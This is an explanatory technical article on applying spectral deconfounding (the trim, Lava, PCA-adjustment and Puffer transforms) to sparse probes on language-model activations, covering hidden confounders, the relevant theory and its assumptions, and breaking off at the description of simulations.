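# Spectral deconfounding of sparse probes on model activations

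## What are sparse probes, concept directions and hidden confounders?

A sparse probe is a statistical model that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is toxic, from a handful of the numbers that a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, use sparse probes to find where a network represents a concept, and they often interpret a probe's weights as the concept's direction. Spectral deconfounding comes from high-dimensional statistics, which deals with data that have about as many variables as observations, or many more. It alters a data matrix before a sparse regression so that unmeasured variables distort the coefficients less. Sparse probes are sparse regressions on very wide data matrices, and many unmeasured attributes vary with their labels, so the method seems like it might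 work for them too.

### The activation matrix and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Stacking these vectors as rows, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), gives an activation matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $p$ columns, one per coordinate of the vectors. Many studies instead keep one row per text. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses only the activations at each prompt's last token, by which point the model has processed the rest of the prompt.

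The choice of coordinates for the columns matters a good deal. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. We have little reason to expect a single coordinate of that vector to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and leave the network's output essentially unchanged. Neurons are the values inside a layer just after a nonlinear function has acted on each coordinate separately. That function breaks this rotational symmetry, so a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own. A third kind of column comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer vector of mostly zeros and then reconstructs the original from it. Each entry of the longer vector is an SAE latent,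 and researchers hope that each latent matches one concept.

Each row also has a label $y$, say 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, fitted so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is high for rows with label 1 and low for the others. The probe is usually fitted with logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the flat boundary that separates the two classes. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) and many other papers use $w$ as the concept direction.

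### Three routes to a sparse probe

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe that puts weight on at most $k$ columns, whereas an ordinary linear probe puts some weight on every column. Checking every set of $k$ columns to find the best one is infeasible even for small problems (there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose 5 neurons out of 10,000), so researchers mostly use faster methods.

The cheapest shortcut is to rank the columns by how far their averages differ between the two classes, keep the top $k$, and fit a probe on those alone. Another is to fit all the columns at once with a penalty on the size of the weights. In ordinary regression this is the lasso, which picks the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

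$$\frac{1}{n}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j| .$$

The penalty on absolute values, also called an L1 penalty, increases by the same amount for every unit of weight, even when the weight is small, and it pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Ridge regression instead uses an L2 penalty, $\sum_j \beta_j^2$. Very small weights add almost nothing to this penalty, so ridge shrinks coefficients without removing them. Given two nearly identical columns, ridge splits the weight between them, while the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, more or less arbitrarily. Probes for yes-or-no labels usually replace the squared error with the logistic loss and keep the same penalties.

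The remaining shortcut is to fit a probe, keep the columns with the largest weights, refit on those, and repeat until only $k$ are left.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, brought these methods together under the name sparse probing and applied them to language models at scale. They probed for more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With $k=1$, they found neurons in the middle layers that are active almost only on French text, or on Go code. Fixing the French neuron at zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. In early layers, by contrast, no single neuron was specific to the phrase "social security". The summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from other phrases, even though each neuron was also active on many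 unrelated ones. This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers regularly use sparse probes on both neurons and SAE latents. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 penalty to select fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, which they then used to predict whether an answer was a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). In Mistral-7B, the selected neurons gave 78.4% accuracy on trivia questions, against 61.7% for the same number of neurons chosen at random. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, and the penalty kept between four and ten, depending on the dataset and the run. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons they checked had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. So although the probe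 predicts well, another set of neurons might have predicted about as well, which is typical of the lasso when its input features are correlated.

Sparse probing of SAE latents has become a standard measure of an autoencoder's quality, on the reasoning that the autoencoder has isolated a concept if one or two latents suffice to predict it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six such measures and found that the most reliable was a version of sparse probing that covers 113 datasets. That version grew out of work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found no consistent gain from probing latents rather than ordinary activations. The number of latents a probe needs can also indicate how widely a concept is spread. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, needed about ten before a probe stopped improving. Gupte, Cai and colleagues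 (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, compared probes on one, two or five latents with probes on all of them, in a small model repeatedly retrained on its own output. After they updated the autoencoder to fit the retrained model, the full probes recovered and the sparse ones did not, because the information was still there but spread over more latents.

### Decoding weights and encoding directions

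A large weight on a column does not necessarily mean that the column encodes the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and their argument also applies to linear probes on model activations because it relies only on linear algebra.

Take two columns. The first contains the signal $s$ that the probe should recover, plus a strong disturbance $d$ that has nothing to do with the signal. The second contains only the disturbance:

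$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

The best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly. The second column carries no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because it cancels the noise.

The probe's decoding weight differs from the concept's encoding direction. The decoding weight, here $(1,-1)$, is what the probe multiplies activations by to predict the label. The encoding direction, here $(1,0)$, is the vector by which activations shift when the concept is present. The misleading weight can also be positive and larger than the other one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes average $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ in the first column and have the same average in the second, but the noise in the two columns is correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to $(1,2)$, so the column without class information gets twice the weight of the other.

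For a single linear probe there is a simple way back. Multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, and the result is proportional to the encoding direction:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w .$$

In the first example, write $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ for the variances of signal and disturbance. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

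which points along the first column, as it should. The formula also shows when the distinction disappears: if the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\Sigma_x$ is a multiple of the identity and the two vectors coincide. Real activations are not like that.

Sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because a column that cancels noise helps the probe even if it contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels containing a signal, a larger distractor and noise, and compared each fitted weight vector with the true encoding direction. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Even the sparse probe put large weights on a patch that contained the distractor but not the signal. Multiplying the weight vectors by the covariance raised all three correlations to at least 0.96.

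This also means that methods for building a sparse probe don't all choose columns by the same criterion. For a two-class label, the difference in class averages is proportional to the covariance between each column and the label, which is what the conversion formula gives for an unpenalised least-squares probe. Ranking columns by this difference therefore ranks them by the size of their entries in the encoding direction. In the example above, this would drop $x_2$ and make the prediction noisier. An L1 penalty, or repeated pruning of small weights, selects columns by how useful they are for decoding and would tend to keep both.

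### Hidden confounders

In these examples the disturbance had no connection with the label. Things get worse when it does.

Suppose someone records the height, shoe size, grip strength and number of adult teeth of every child in a primary school, and uses them to predict vocabulary. Children with bigger feet will tend to know more words because they tend to be older. Age is a hidden confounder here, meaning an unmeasured variable related to both the predictors and the response. It affects every column of the table.

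In probing, a hidden confounder is an unlabelled attribute that shifts the activations and is correlated with the label. Imagine a toxicity probe whose training set comes from a sports site, where 80% of the toxic comments are about football and only 20% of the harmless ones are. Let toxicity shift the activations by a vector $a$, and let football shift them by a vector $g$. The difference between the class averages is then

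$$a + (0.8 - 0.2)\,g = a + 0.6\,g .$$

The direction meant to represent toxicity now includes more than half of the football vector. A fitted probe will usually give football some weight too, because comments about football are more likely to be toxic in this dataset. Multiplying by the covariance does not help. Haufe and colleagues state that their conversion cannot separate correlated processes.

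Gurnee and colleagues also warned that if a dataset contains only people's names, labelled as politicians or not, probing cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for anything political. They advised choosing negative examples that separate the concept from its correlates, but this works only for correlates the researcher has thought of.

The analogy between the school and the probe is imperfect. In the statisticians' regression problem, the predictors affect the response, and the true coefficients are those direct effects. With a probe, the text of a comment determines both the activations and the toxicity label, and the activations don't cause the label, so it is less obvious what the "true" coefficients would be.

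### Singular values and the proposal

Any activation matrix can be written as

$$X = U D V^\top ,$$

its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors, perpendicular directions in activation space. If each column of $X$ has average zero, the first of them is the direction along which the rows vary most, the next is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. (These are the same directions that principal component analysis, or PCA, finds.) $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the singular values $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much variation lies along each direction: the variance is $d_i^2/n$. The columns of $U$, the left singular vectors, record where each row falls along each direction, up to scale.

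In a version of the football example with invented numbers, every column has background noise of variance 1, football shifts 1,000 columns by 0.2 each, and toxicity shifts 5 columns by 0.5 each. The football shift is smaller in any one column, but it adds up across many columns. Half of the comments are about football, so the variance along the football direction is $1 + \tfrac14 \times 1000 \times 0.2^2 = 11$. The variance along the toxicity direction, ignoring its correlation with football, is $1 + \tfrac14 \times 5 \times 0.5^2 \approx 1.3$. Football will therefore dominate the top singular vector, and toxicity will hardly stand out from the noise.

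*Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) presents a method for this kind of situation, with genetic studies as the prime example. The method reduces the large singular values of the data matrix, keeps its singular vectors, and runs the lasso on the adjusted data. The paper's preferred version, the trim transform, caps the large singular values at the median. The confounder doesn't have to be identified or measured. For a language model, the proposal is to shrink the top singular values of the activation matrix, fit the sparse probe to the adjusted data, and use the probe's weights as the concept's direction. These are decoding weights, not yet an encoding direction.

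## How does spectral deconfounding work?

Ordinary sparse regression assumes that a few measured columns affect the response and that everything else is noise. Ćevid and colleagues add a third ingredient, a set of unseen variables that disturb both sides:

$$Y = X\beta + H\delta + \nu, \qquad X = H\Gamma + E .$$

Here $Y$ holds the $n$ responses and $X$ is the $n \times p$ data matrix. The vector $\beta$ is sparse, with only $s$ of its $p$ entries nonzero. $H$ has one column for each of $q$ hidden confounders, normalized to be uncorrelated with variance 1. $\delta$ holds the confounders' effects on the response, and $\Gamma$ holds their effects on the columns of $X$. $E$ is what $X$ would be without the confounders, and $\nu$ is noise.

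For the schoolchildren, $Y$ is vocabulary, $H$ is age, $\Gamma$ describes how fast feet and grip strength grow with age, and $\delta$ describes how fast vocabulary grows with age. Presumably $\beta$ is zero everywhere, since neither foot size nor grip strength affects vocabulary.

The aim is to recover $\beta$. If someone only wants to guess the vocabulary of other children at the same school, shoe size is a perfectly good predictor and there is nothing to fix. But Scheidegger, Guo and Bühlmann (2023), in *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models*, point out that a confounder may act differently in new data, and then a predictor that relies on it fails. (Try the shoe-size rule on adults.)

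### The bias

With unlimited data, least squares returns $\mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, where the covariances are those of a single row. Substituting the model for $Y$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(X)\beta + \mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\delta\big) = \beta + b, \qquad b = \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta .$$

So regression estimates $\beta + b$, where $Xb$ is the best linear prediction of the confounders' contribution $H\delta$ from $X$. The rest of $H\delta$ is uncorrelated with $X$ and only adds noise. We can therefore drop $H$ and write $Y = X(\beta+b) + \epsilon$.

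We cannot separate $\beta$ from $b$ in the sum $\beta + b$ using the data alone, so any method for recovering $\beta$ has to assume something about $b$. Spectral deconfounding assumes that $b$ is spread thinly over many columns.

The football numbers from the previous section show why that can be reasonable. Keep only the 1,000 columns that football shifts by 0.2. Since half of the comments are about football, scaling it to variance 1 makes its effect on each column 0.1. Write $\gamma$ for the vector of these effects. Its squared length is $1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. With a single confounder and background noise of variance 1, the bias formula simplifies to

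$$b = \frac{\delta}{\|\gamma\|_2^2 + 1}\,\gamma ,$$

so each entry of $b$ is $0.1\,\delta/11 \approx 0.009\,\delta$, less than a hundredth of football's effect on the response.

Now suppose football affected only one column, with the same total strength. That column's entry in $\gamma$ would be $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, and its entry in $b$ would be $0.29\,\delta$. The vector $b$ would have the same length as before, but its only nonzero entry would look just like a real coefficient. The method therefore needs dense confounding.

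When a confounder affects every column by an amount of order one, the length of $b$ is roughly $|\delta|/\sqrt{p}$. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, call this a blessing of dimensionality because the bias shrinks as the number of columns grows.

### Why a small bias still does damage

It would be natural to conclude that such a small $b$ is harmless. But the variance of $Xb$ in the football example is

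$$b^\top \mathrm{Cov}(X)\, b = \tfrac{10}{11}\,\delta^2 \approx 0.91\,\delta^2 .$$

A thousand tiny coefficients together reproduce 91% of football's effect on the response, because football moves all the columns at once. *Doubly Debiased Lasso* (Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann, 2020) explains that although $b$ is small, its direction keeps $Xb$ from being small.

In the example, $b$ is parallel to $\gamma$, the direction along which the data vary most. With $q$ confounders and equal background noise in every direction, $b$ lies exactly in the span of the top $q$ eigenvectors of $\mathrm{Cov}(X)$. Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026) explain in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* that this still holds approximately when the noise differs across directions, as long as the variance due to the confounders is much larger than the rest. With enough rows, the leading right singular vectors of $X$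 recover the same span. When Ćevid and colleagues simulated data with ten confounders, $b$ had much larger projections onto the first ten singular vectors than onto any later ones.

The lasso is sensitive to this because it brings in columns according to their covariance with the part of the response it hasn't yet explained. The confounder contributes $\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,b = \Gamma^\top\delta$ to those covariances. In the example, that is $0.1\,\delta$ for each of the 1,000 columns, or eleven times the column's entry in $b$. In a finite sample, some columns will have slightly stronger covariances than others by chance, and the lasso selects those as proxies for football.

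### The algorithm

1. Centre the columns of $X$ and the response, and compute the singular value decomposition $X = UDV^\top$.
2. Choose a new value $\tilde d_i$ for each singular value $d_i$. The trim transform uses $\tilde d_i = \min(d_i, \tau)$, with $\tau$ the median singular value.
3. Form the matrix $F = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde d_1/d_1, \dots, \tilde d_r/d_r)\,U^\top$, where $r = \min(n,p)$.
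4. Multiply both sides of the regression by it: $\tilde X = FX = U\tilde D V^\top$ and $\tilde Y = FY$.
5. Run the lasso of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde X$.

$F$ multiplies from the left, so it mixes rows but not columns, and the coefficient on column 17 still belongs to column 17. Since $F$ multiplies both $X$ and $Y$, the equation still holds with the same coefficients: $\tilde Y = \tilde X(\beta + b) + F\epsilon$.

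So the bias $b$ hasn't gone anywhere. What has changed is how much the lasso can gain by fitting it. The squared error that the lasso now minimises is

$$\|F(Y - X\beta)\|_2^2 = \sum_i \Big(\frac{\tilde d_i}{d_i}\Big)^2 \big(u_i^\top (Y - X\beta)\big)^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th column of $U$. If the cap reduces a singular value to a tenth of its size, errors along that direction count for a hundredth of what they did. Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann (2025) use the same criterion to grow decision trees in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests*, and describe it in these terms: trimming reduces the loss along the first few principal components, which is where most of the confounding is.

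In the football example, if there are enough rows, every direction other than football's has variance very close to 1. Trimming then reduces the variance along football's direction from 11 to 1. The variance of $Xb$ falls from $0.91\,\delta^2$ to $0.08\,\delta^2$. The covariance that could mislead the lasso falls from $0.1\,\delta$ to $0.009\,\delta$ per column, which is small enough for the noise or the penalty to mask easily.

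The penalty is essential. Bühlmann and Ćevid note that if $X$ has more rows than columns and full rank, unpenalised least squares gives the same coefficients for any positive values of the $\tilde d_i$. Nava and colleagues make the same point about boosting, which builds a predictor in many small steps. The transformed loss only slows the learning of the confounded directions, and a model that trains for long enough will fit them anyway, so training has to stop early.

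Building the $n \times n$ matrix $F$ is unnecessary, because $U$, $\tilde D$ and $V$ give $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Most of the computation is in the decomposition, which takes on the order of $\min(n^2p,\, np^2)$ operations. The method adds about three lines of code to an ordinary lasso, by Bühlmann and Ćevid's count.

### Why a sparse signal survives

Shrinking the data's strongest directions can also destroy the signal, depending on how much of $X\beta$ lies along those directions.

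In the football example, let $\beta$ be 1 on five columns and 0 on the other 995. The signal $X\beta$ has a variance of 5.25, of which 5 comes from the background noise and $(5 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.25$ from football. Trimming reduces this variance to 5, a loss of about 5%, while the confounding term $Xb$ loses 91% of its variance.

If the top singular vector has entries of equal size in all $p$ columns, its squared cosine with a vector that has $s$ equal non-zero entries is at most $s/p$, or 0.5% for five columns out of 1,000. But the vector $b$ points along the direction that trimming shrinks.

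This argument depends on both the sparsity of $\beta$ and the spread of the singular vectors across columns. Ćevid and colleagues say that $\beta$ is very unlikely to align with the leading singular vectors if those vectors are "sufficiently random". If a leading singular vector and $\beta$ were both concentrated on the same few columns, the adjustment would shrink the signal along with the confounder.

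A column also needs some variance of its own. Scheidegger and colleagues, who extend the method to curved relationships, work with the share of each column's variance that doesn't come from the confounders. For independent background noise this share is

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\|\Gamma_j\|_2^2 + \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the background variance of column $j$ and $\Gamma_j$ holds the confounders' effects on it. Their guarantee requires the smallest share to stay away from zero. In the football example every column has a share of 99%, so there is plenty left to work with. A column that owed 90% of its variance to football would have only a tenth left from which to estimate its coefficient.

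### Four ways to change the singular values

The trim transform is one of several options, three of which are older. The table shows the effect of each on a made-up spectrum of seven singular values with median 4. In this example, PCA adjustment removes two components, and Lava uses the median as its threshold.

| Method | New value of $d_i$ | 40, 10, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | $\min(d_i, \tau)$ | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 0.5 |
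| PCA adjustment | 0 for the first $\hat q$, else $d_i$ | 0, 0, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0.5 |
| Lava | $\tau d_i / \sqrt{\tau^2 + d_i^2}$ | 3.98, 3.71, 3.12, 2.83, 2.40, 1.79, 0.50 |
| Puffer | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

**PCA adjustment** is the standard approach in genetics, where ancestry affects many measured variants at once. It regresses every column and the response on the first $\hat q$ principal components and keeps the residuals. This leaves all the other directions intact, so it adds little noise. But someone has to choose $\hat q$. If only the first direction in the table is confounded, removing two needlessly discards the second and any signal in it. If three are confounded, removing two leaves the third at its full value of 5, and it becomes the strongest direction in the data. Some methods find the right number given enough data, but Ćevid and colleagues warn that this can be hard in finite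 samples or when the model is slightly wrong.

**The trim transform** avoids this choice. Bühlmann and Ćevid point out that PCA adjustment, oddly, makes the largest singular values the smallest. Trimming leaves them tied for largest, so some of the signal along those directions remains. But trimming shrinks every direction in the upper half of the spectrum, whether or not a confounder affected it (the 5 in the table becomes a 4). When there is no confounding, the estimates are typically slightly noisier than the plain lasso's.

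**Lava** comes from Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, who weren't thinking about confounding at all. They wanted good predictions when the coefficient vector is a sparse part plus a dense part, so they fitted both parts at once with a different penalty on each:

$$\min_{\beta,\, b}\; \Big\{ \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j b_j^2 + \frac1n \|Y - X\beta - Xb\|_2^2 \Big\} .$$

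This doesn't look like a spectral adjustment, but it is one. Hold $\beta$ fixed and solve for $b$, which is a ridge regression. Let $\rho_i$ be the residual $Y - X\beta$ along $u_i$, and let $c$ be the part of $b$ along the matching right singular vector. The terms that involve $c$ are $(\rho_i - d_i c)^2/n + \lambda_2 c^2$, and their minimum over $c$ is

$$\frac{\rho_i^2}{n} \cdot \frac{n\lambda_2}{n\lambda_2 + d_i^2} .$$

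Each squared residual therefore gets a weight that decreases as $d_i$ increases. The resulting problem is a lasso for $\beta$ on transformed data, whose singular values are given in the table with $\tau = \sqrt{n\lambda_2}$.

Lava turns out to be a smooth version of the trim transform. Ćevid and colleagues show that

$$\tfrac12 \min(d_i, \tau) \;\le\; \frac{\tau d_i}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + d_i^2}} \;\le\; \min(d_i, \tau) .$$

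These bounds hold because the middle expression equals $m \cdot M/\sqrt{m^2 + M^2}$, where $m$ is the smaller of $d_i$ and $\tau$ and $M$ is the larger. The fraction multiplying $m$ always lies between $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ and 1, so the lower bound holds even with 0.71 in place of one half. The gap is widest at the threshold, where Lava turns 4 into 2.83 and trimming leaves it at 4.

Lava's drawbacks are that it shrinks every direction at least a little and has a second penalty to set. Ćevid and colleagues suggest $\lambda_2 = \tau^2/n$, with $\tau$ the median singular value, which leaves only $\lambda_1$ to choose. Nava and colleagues derive the same transformation from a model that geneticists use, in which the entries of $b$ are random draws from a normal distribution. In that model $n\lambda_2$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of those draws, so one can estimate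 $\lambda_2$ from the data.

**The Puffer transform** sets every singular value to 1. Jia and Rohe (2012) proposed it in *Preconditioning to comply with the Irrepresentable Condition*, again without confounders in mind. They wanted to stop the lasso from picking the wrong columns, which it does when the relevant and irrelevant ones are too strongly correlated, however much data there is. In one simulation with 200 rows and 10,000 columns, every pair of columns had a correlation of about 0.9, as a single factor shared by all the columns would produce. The transform reduced the average correlation to 0.005.

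When there are at least as many rows as columns, the Puffer transform makes the columns exactly orthogonal and equal in length, much as whitening does. The lasso then moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. This would help with dense confounding because the thousand entries of $0.009\,\delta$ would disappear and the five real coefficients would stay.

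The drawback is that the transform gives the most weight to errors along the weakest directions, where noise most easily swamps the signal. Raising a singular value of 0.5 to 1 and lowering one of 40 to 1 gives squared errors along the weaker direction 6,400 times the weight of those along the stronger. When $n$ and $p$ are close, some singular values are nearly zero and noise can overwhelm the signal completely. Jia and Rohe found poor results in this case in several simulations.

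Of the four, the trim transform seems like the sensible default because it doesn't require an estimate of the number of confounders and never amplifies a weak direction.

### Choosing the penalty

All four methods still need a value for the lasso penalty $\lambda$. The usual way to choose it is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data for many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the value whose fit best predicts the rest. Under hidden confounding, cross-validation picks too small a penalty.

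This happens because the held-out rows have the same confounders as the training rows, so $\beta + b$ predicts them better than $\beta$ does. In the football example, football's contribution has variance $\delta^2$. A model with coefficients $\beta$ would leave all of that variance unexplained, while a model with $\beta + b$ would leave only $0.09\,\delta^2$. Cross-validation therefore favors a small penalty, which lets the model include extra columns that approximate $Xb$.

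Bühlmann and Ćevid recommend transforming the full data set before cross-validating on $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. This helps because the transformation has already made $Xb$ small, so fitting it gains much less ($0.08\,\delta^2$ rather than $0.91\,\delta^2$ in the example). They acknowledge that this is only a partial correction. The held-out data are also not fully separate from the rest, because $F$ mixes the rows.

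Jia and Rohe argued instead that, for the Puffer transform, the test data should stay untransformed. They tried several versions of cross-validation, but none selected columns adequately. They ended up refitting each candidate set of columns by least squares on the original data and comparing the results with BIC, a score that penalizes every extra column. This is reasonable in their setting, which has no confounders, but when there are confounders, refitting on the original data would reintroduce $b$.

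Ćevid and colleagues found that the choice of penalty matters a lot for the Puffer transform but much less for trimming and Lava. They suggest a penalty slightly above the cross-validated value for estimating $\beta$, though a smaller one may be fine for a generous list of candidate columns. Bühlmann and Ćevid mention stability selection as an alternative, which refits the model on many random subsets of the rows and keeps the columns selected most often.

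For a $k$-sparse probe, it is easier to fix the number of columns in advance and take the largest $\lambda$ that selects that many, as Ćevid and colleagues did when they compared methods on gene data. This works as long as $k$ isn't chosen by held-out accuracy, which would favour extra columns for the same reason that cross-validation favours a small $\lambda$.

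## What does the theory guarantee, and how does the method perform on data?

Ćevid and colleagues prove that when confounding is dense, a lasso on trimmed data recovers the sparse coefficients about as accurately as an ordinary lasso would if there were no confounders at all. Their Theorem 1 bounds the error by

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\|_1 \;\le\; C\,\frac{s\,\sigma}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\log(p)/n}\,.$$

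The left side is the sum of the absolute errors over all $p$ coefficients. On the right, $C$ is a constant, $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{Cov}(X)$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which includes the part of the confounders' effect that $X$ can't predict. The bound holds with probability approaching 1 as $n$ and $p$ grow. The penalty $\lambda$ has to be proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\log p / n}$, as in the usual lasso theory.

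Quadrupling the number of rows halves this bound, while going from 1,000 columns to 10,000 raises it by only about 15%. Because the constant is unknown, the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't give its size for any particular dataset. It also bounds only the error in the coefficients and doesn't guarantee that the fit selects the right columns. The fit can't miss a true coefficient larger than the total error, but it may give small weights to many irrelevant columns. This is a drawback for sparse probes, since people often want to know which columns are relevant.

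The theorem follows from a more general bound, which holds with high probability for any transformation $F$ that enlarges nothing:

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\|_1 \le C_1\frac{s\lambda}{\phi^2} + C_2\frac{\|\tilde X b\|_2^2}{n\lambda} .$$

The first term is the usual lasso error, where $\phi$ measures how much of a sparse signal remains in the transformed data. The second is the error from the confounders. Shrinking the singular values more reduces the second term, but it may also reduce $\phi$ and so increase the first. The theorem's assumptions limit both terms.

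### What the theorem assumes

Assumption A1 (dense confounding) requires the smallest singular value of $\Gamma$, the matrix of the confounders' effects on the columns, to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt p$. With a single confounder, this singular value is the length of the vector of effects. In the football example the length is $0.1\sqrt p$, provided football shifts every new column as much as the old ones. If football shifted only the same 1,000 columns as we added more, the length would stay at $\sqrt{10}$ and A1 would fail.

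A1 requires confounding to be both strong and spread across many columns. The theorem requires the variance of every column to stay bounded, which rules out a very large effect on any one column. A confounder's effects can therefore reach a length of order $\sqrt p$ only if it affects a fixed share of the columns. With several confounders, every combination of them must affect a fixed share. This happens with high probability if the effects are independent random draws with mean zero and there are few confounders relative to columns. Under A1, the length of the bias vector $b$ is at most of order $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt p$.

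Assumption A2 is that the largest singular value after the transformation is at most of order $\sqrt p$. Dense confounders produce singular values of order $\sqrt{np}$, as Nava and colleagues point out, so the original matrix fails A2 and the theorem doesn't cover the plain lasso. The median singular value is of order $\sqrt p$ when there are more columns than rows, so capping at the median satisfies A2. Any other fixed percentile would do too. Together, A1 and A2 give

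$$\|\tilde X b\|_2 \le \lambda_{\max}(\tilde X)\,\|b\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt p \cdot \|\delta\|_2/\sqrt p\big) = O(\|\delta\|_2),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\tilde X)$ is the largest singular value. Without trimming, $\|Xb\|_2$ can be of order $\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_2$. With 200 rows the difference is a factor of about 14, up to constants.

Assumption A3 is that the transformation doesn't shrink the signal too much. If a coefficient vector has at least a fifth of its total absolute weight on the $s$ columns that matter, multiplying the transformed data by it must give a reasonably large result (formally, $\phi^2$ must be at least a constant times $\kappa$).

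A3 is the hardest of the three to verify because it depends on the singular vectors as well as the singular values. Ćevid and colleagues prove it for PCA adjustment with a fixed number of confounders. They extend the proof to trimming when the median singular value is comparable to the largest one that the confounders didn't inflate, and they believe A3 holds much more widely. Guo and colleagues later proved a closely related condition for the trim transform, but the number of nonzero coefficients their proof allows falls with the fifth power of the number of confounders.

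The first of two further conditions is that the background $E$ has no directions much stronger than the rest. Ulmer and colleagues explain that such directions would make the background's structure hard to distinguish from the confounders'. Nava and colleagues tested this by inflating the background until it dominated the singular values. Setting the amount of shrinkage from the median singular value then worked less well than using the response to help estimate it.

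The other condition is that the rows of $X$ and $H$ are jointly Gaussian. This makes the part of $H\delta$ that $X$ can't predict independent of $X$, not merely uncorrelated with it, and the proof uses that independence. Ćevid and colleagues suspect that being uncorrelated might be enough. Football violates the condition because whether a comment is about football is a binary variable. Guo and colleagues later allow non-Gaussian confounders, so this assumption seems less worrying than the others. They also weaken A1 by allowing the share of columns that a confounder affects to go to zero as $p$ grows, provided there are far more columns than rows.

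### More rows than columns

So far there have been at least as many columns as rows. When $n$ is larger than $p$, the median singular value grows like $\sqrt n$, and trimming no longer makes $\|\tilde X b\|_2^2/n$ vanish as rows are added. The bound becomes

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\|_1 \;\le\; C\left(\frac{s\,\sigma}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\log(p)/n} \;+\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{s}{\kappa\,p}}\right).$$

The second term doesn't contain $n$, so an error of order $\sqrt s\,\sigma/\sqrt p$ can remain however many rows one collects, because $b$ depends on how the confounders affect the columns. Only more columns would reduce this error. When Ćevid and colleagues increased the sample size in a simulation, the error of the adjusted estimates fell at first and then seemed to level off above zero, though still well below the plain lasso's.

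Even this bound requires a larger penalty than usual. The standard penalty goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the transformation has no effect on a fit without a penalty. In the football example, an unpenalized fit would have a total error of $9.1\,|\delta|$, the sum of the entries of $b$, while the floor for five real coefficients is on the order of $\sqrt5\,\|b\|_2 \approx 0.64\,|\delta|$. So a researcher with many rows has to set the penalty higher than cross-validation would.

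### Simulations

The main simulations of Ćevid and colleagues have 200 rows, 600 columns and six hidden confounders. Five coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero. The confounders' effects on the columns and on the response are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of the noise is 2 in each column and 1 in the response. Each result is an average over 4,096 runs, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation unless stated otherwise.

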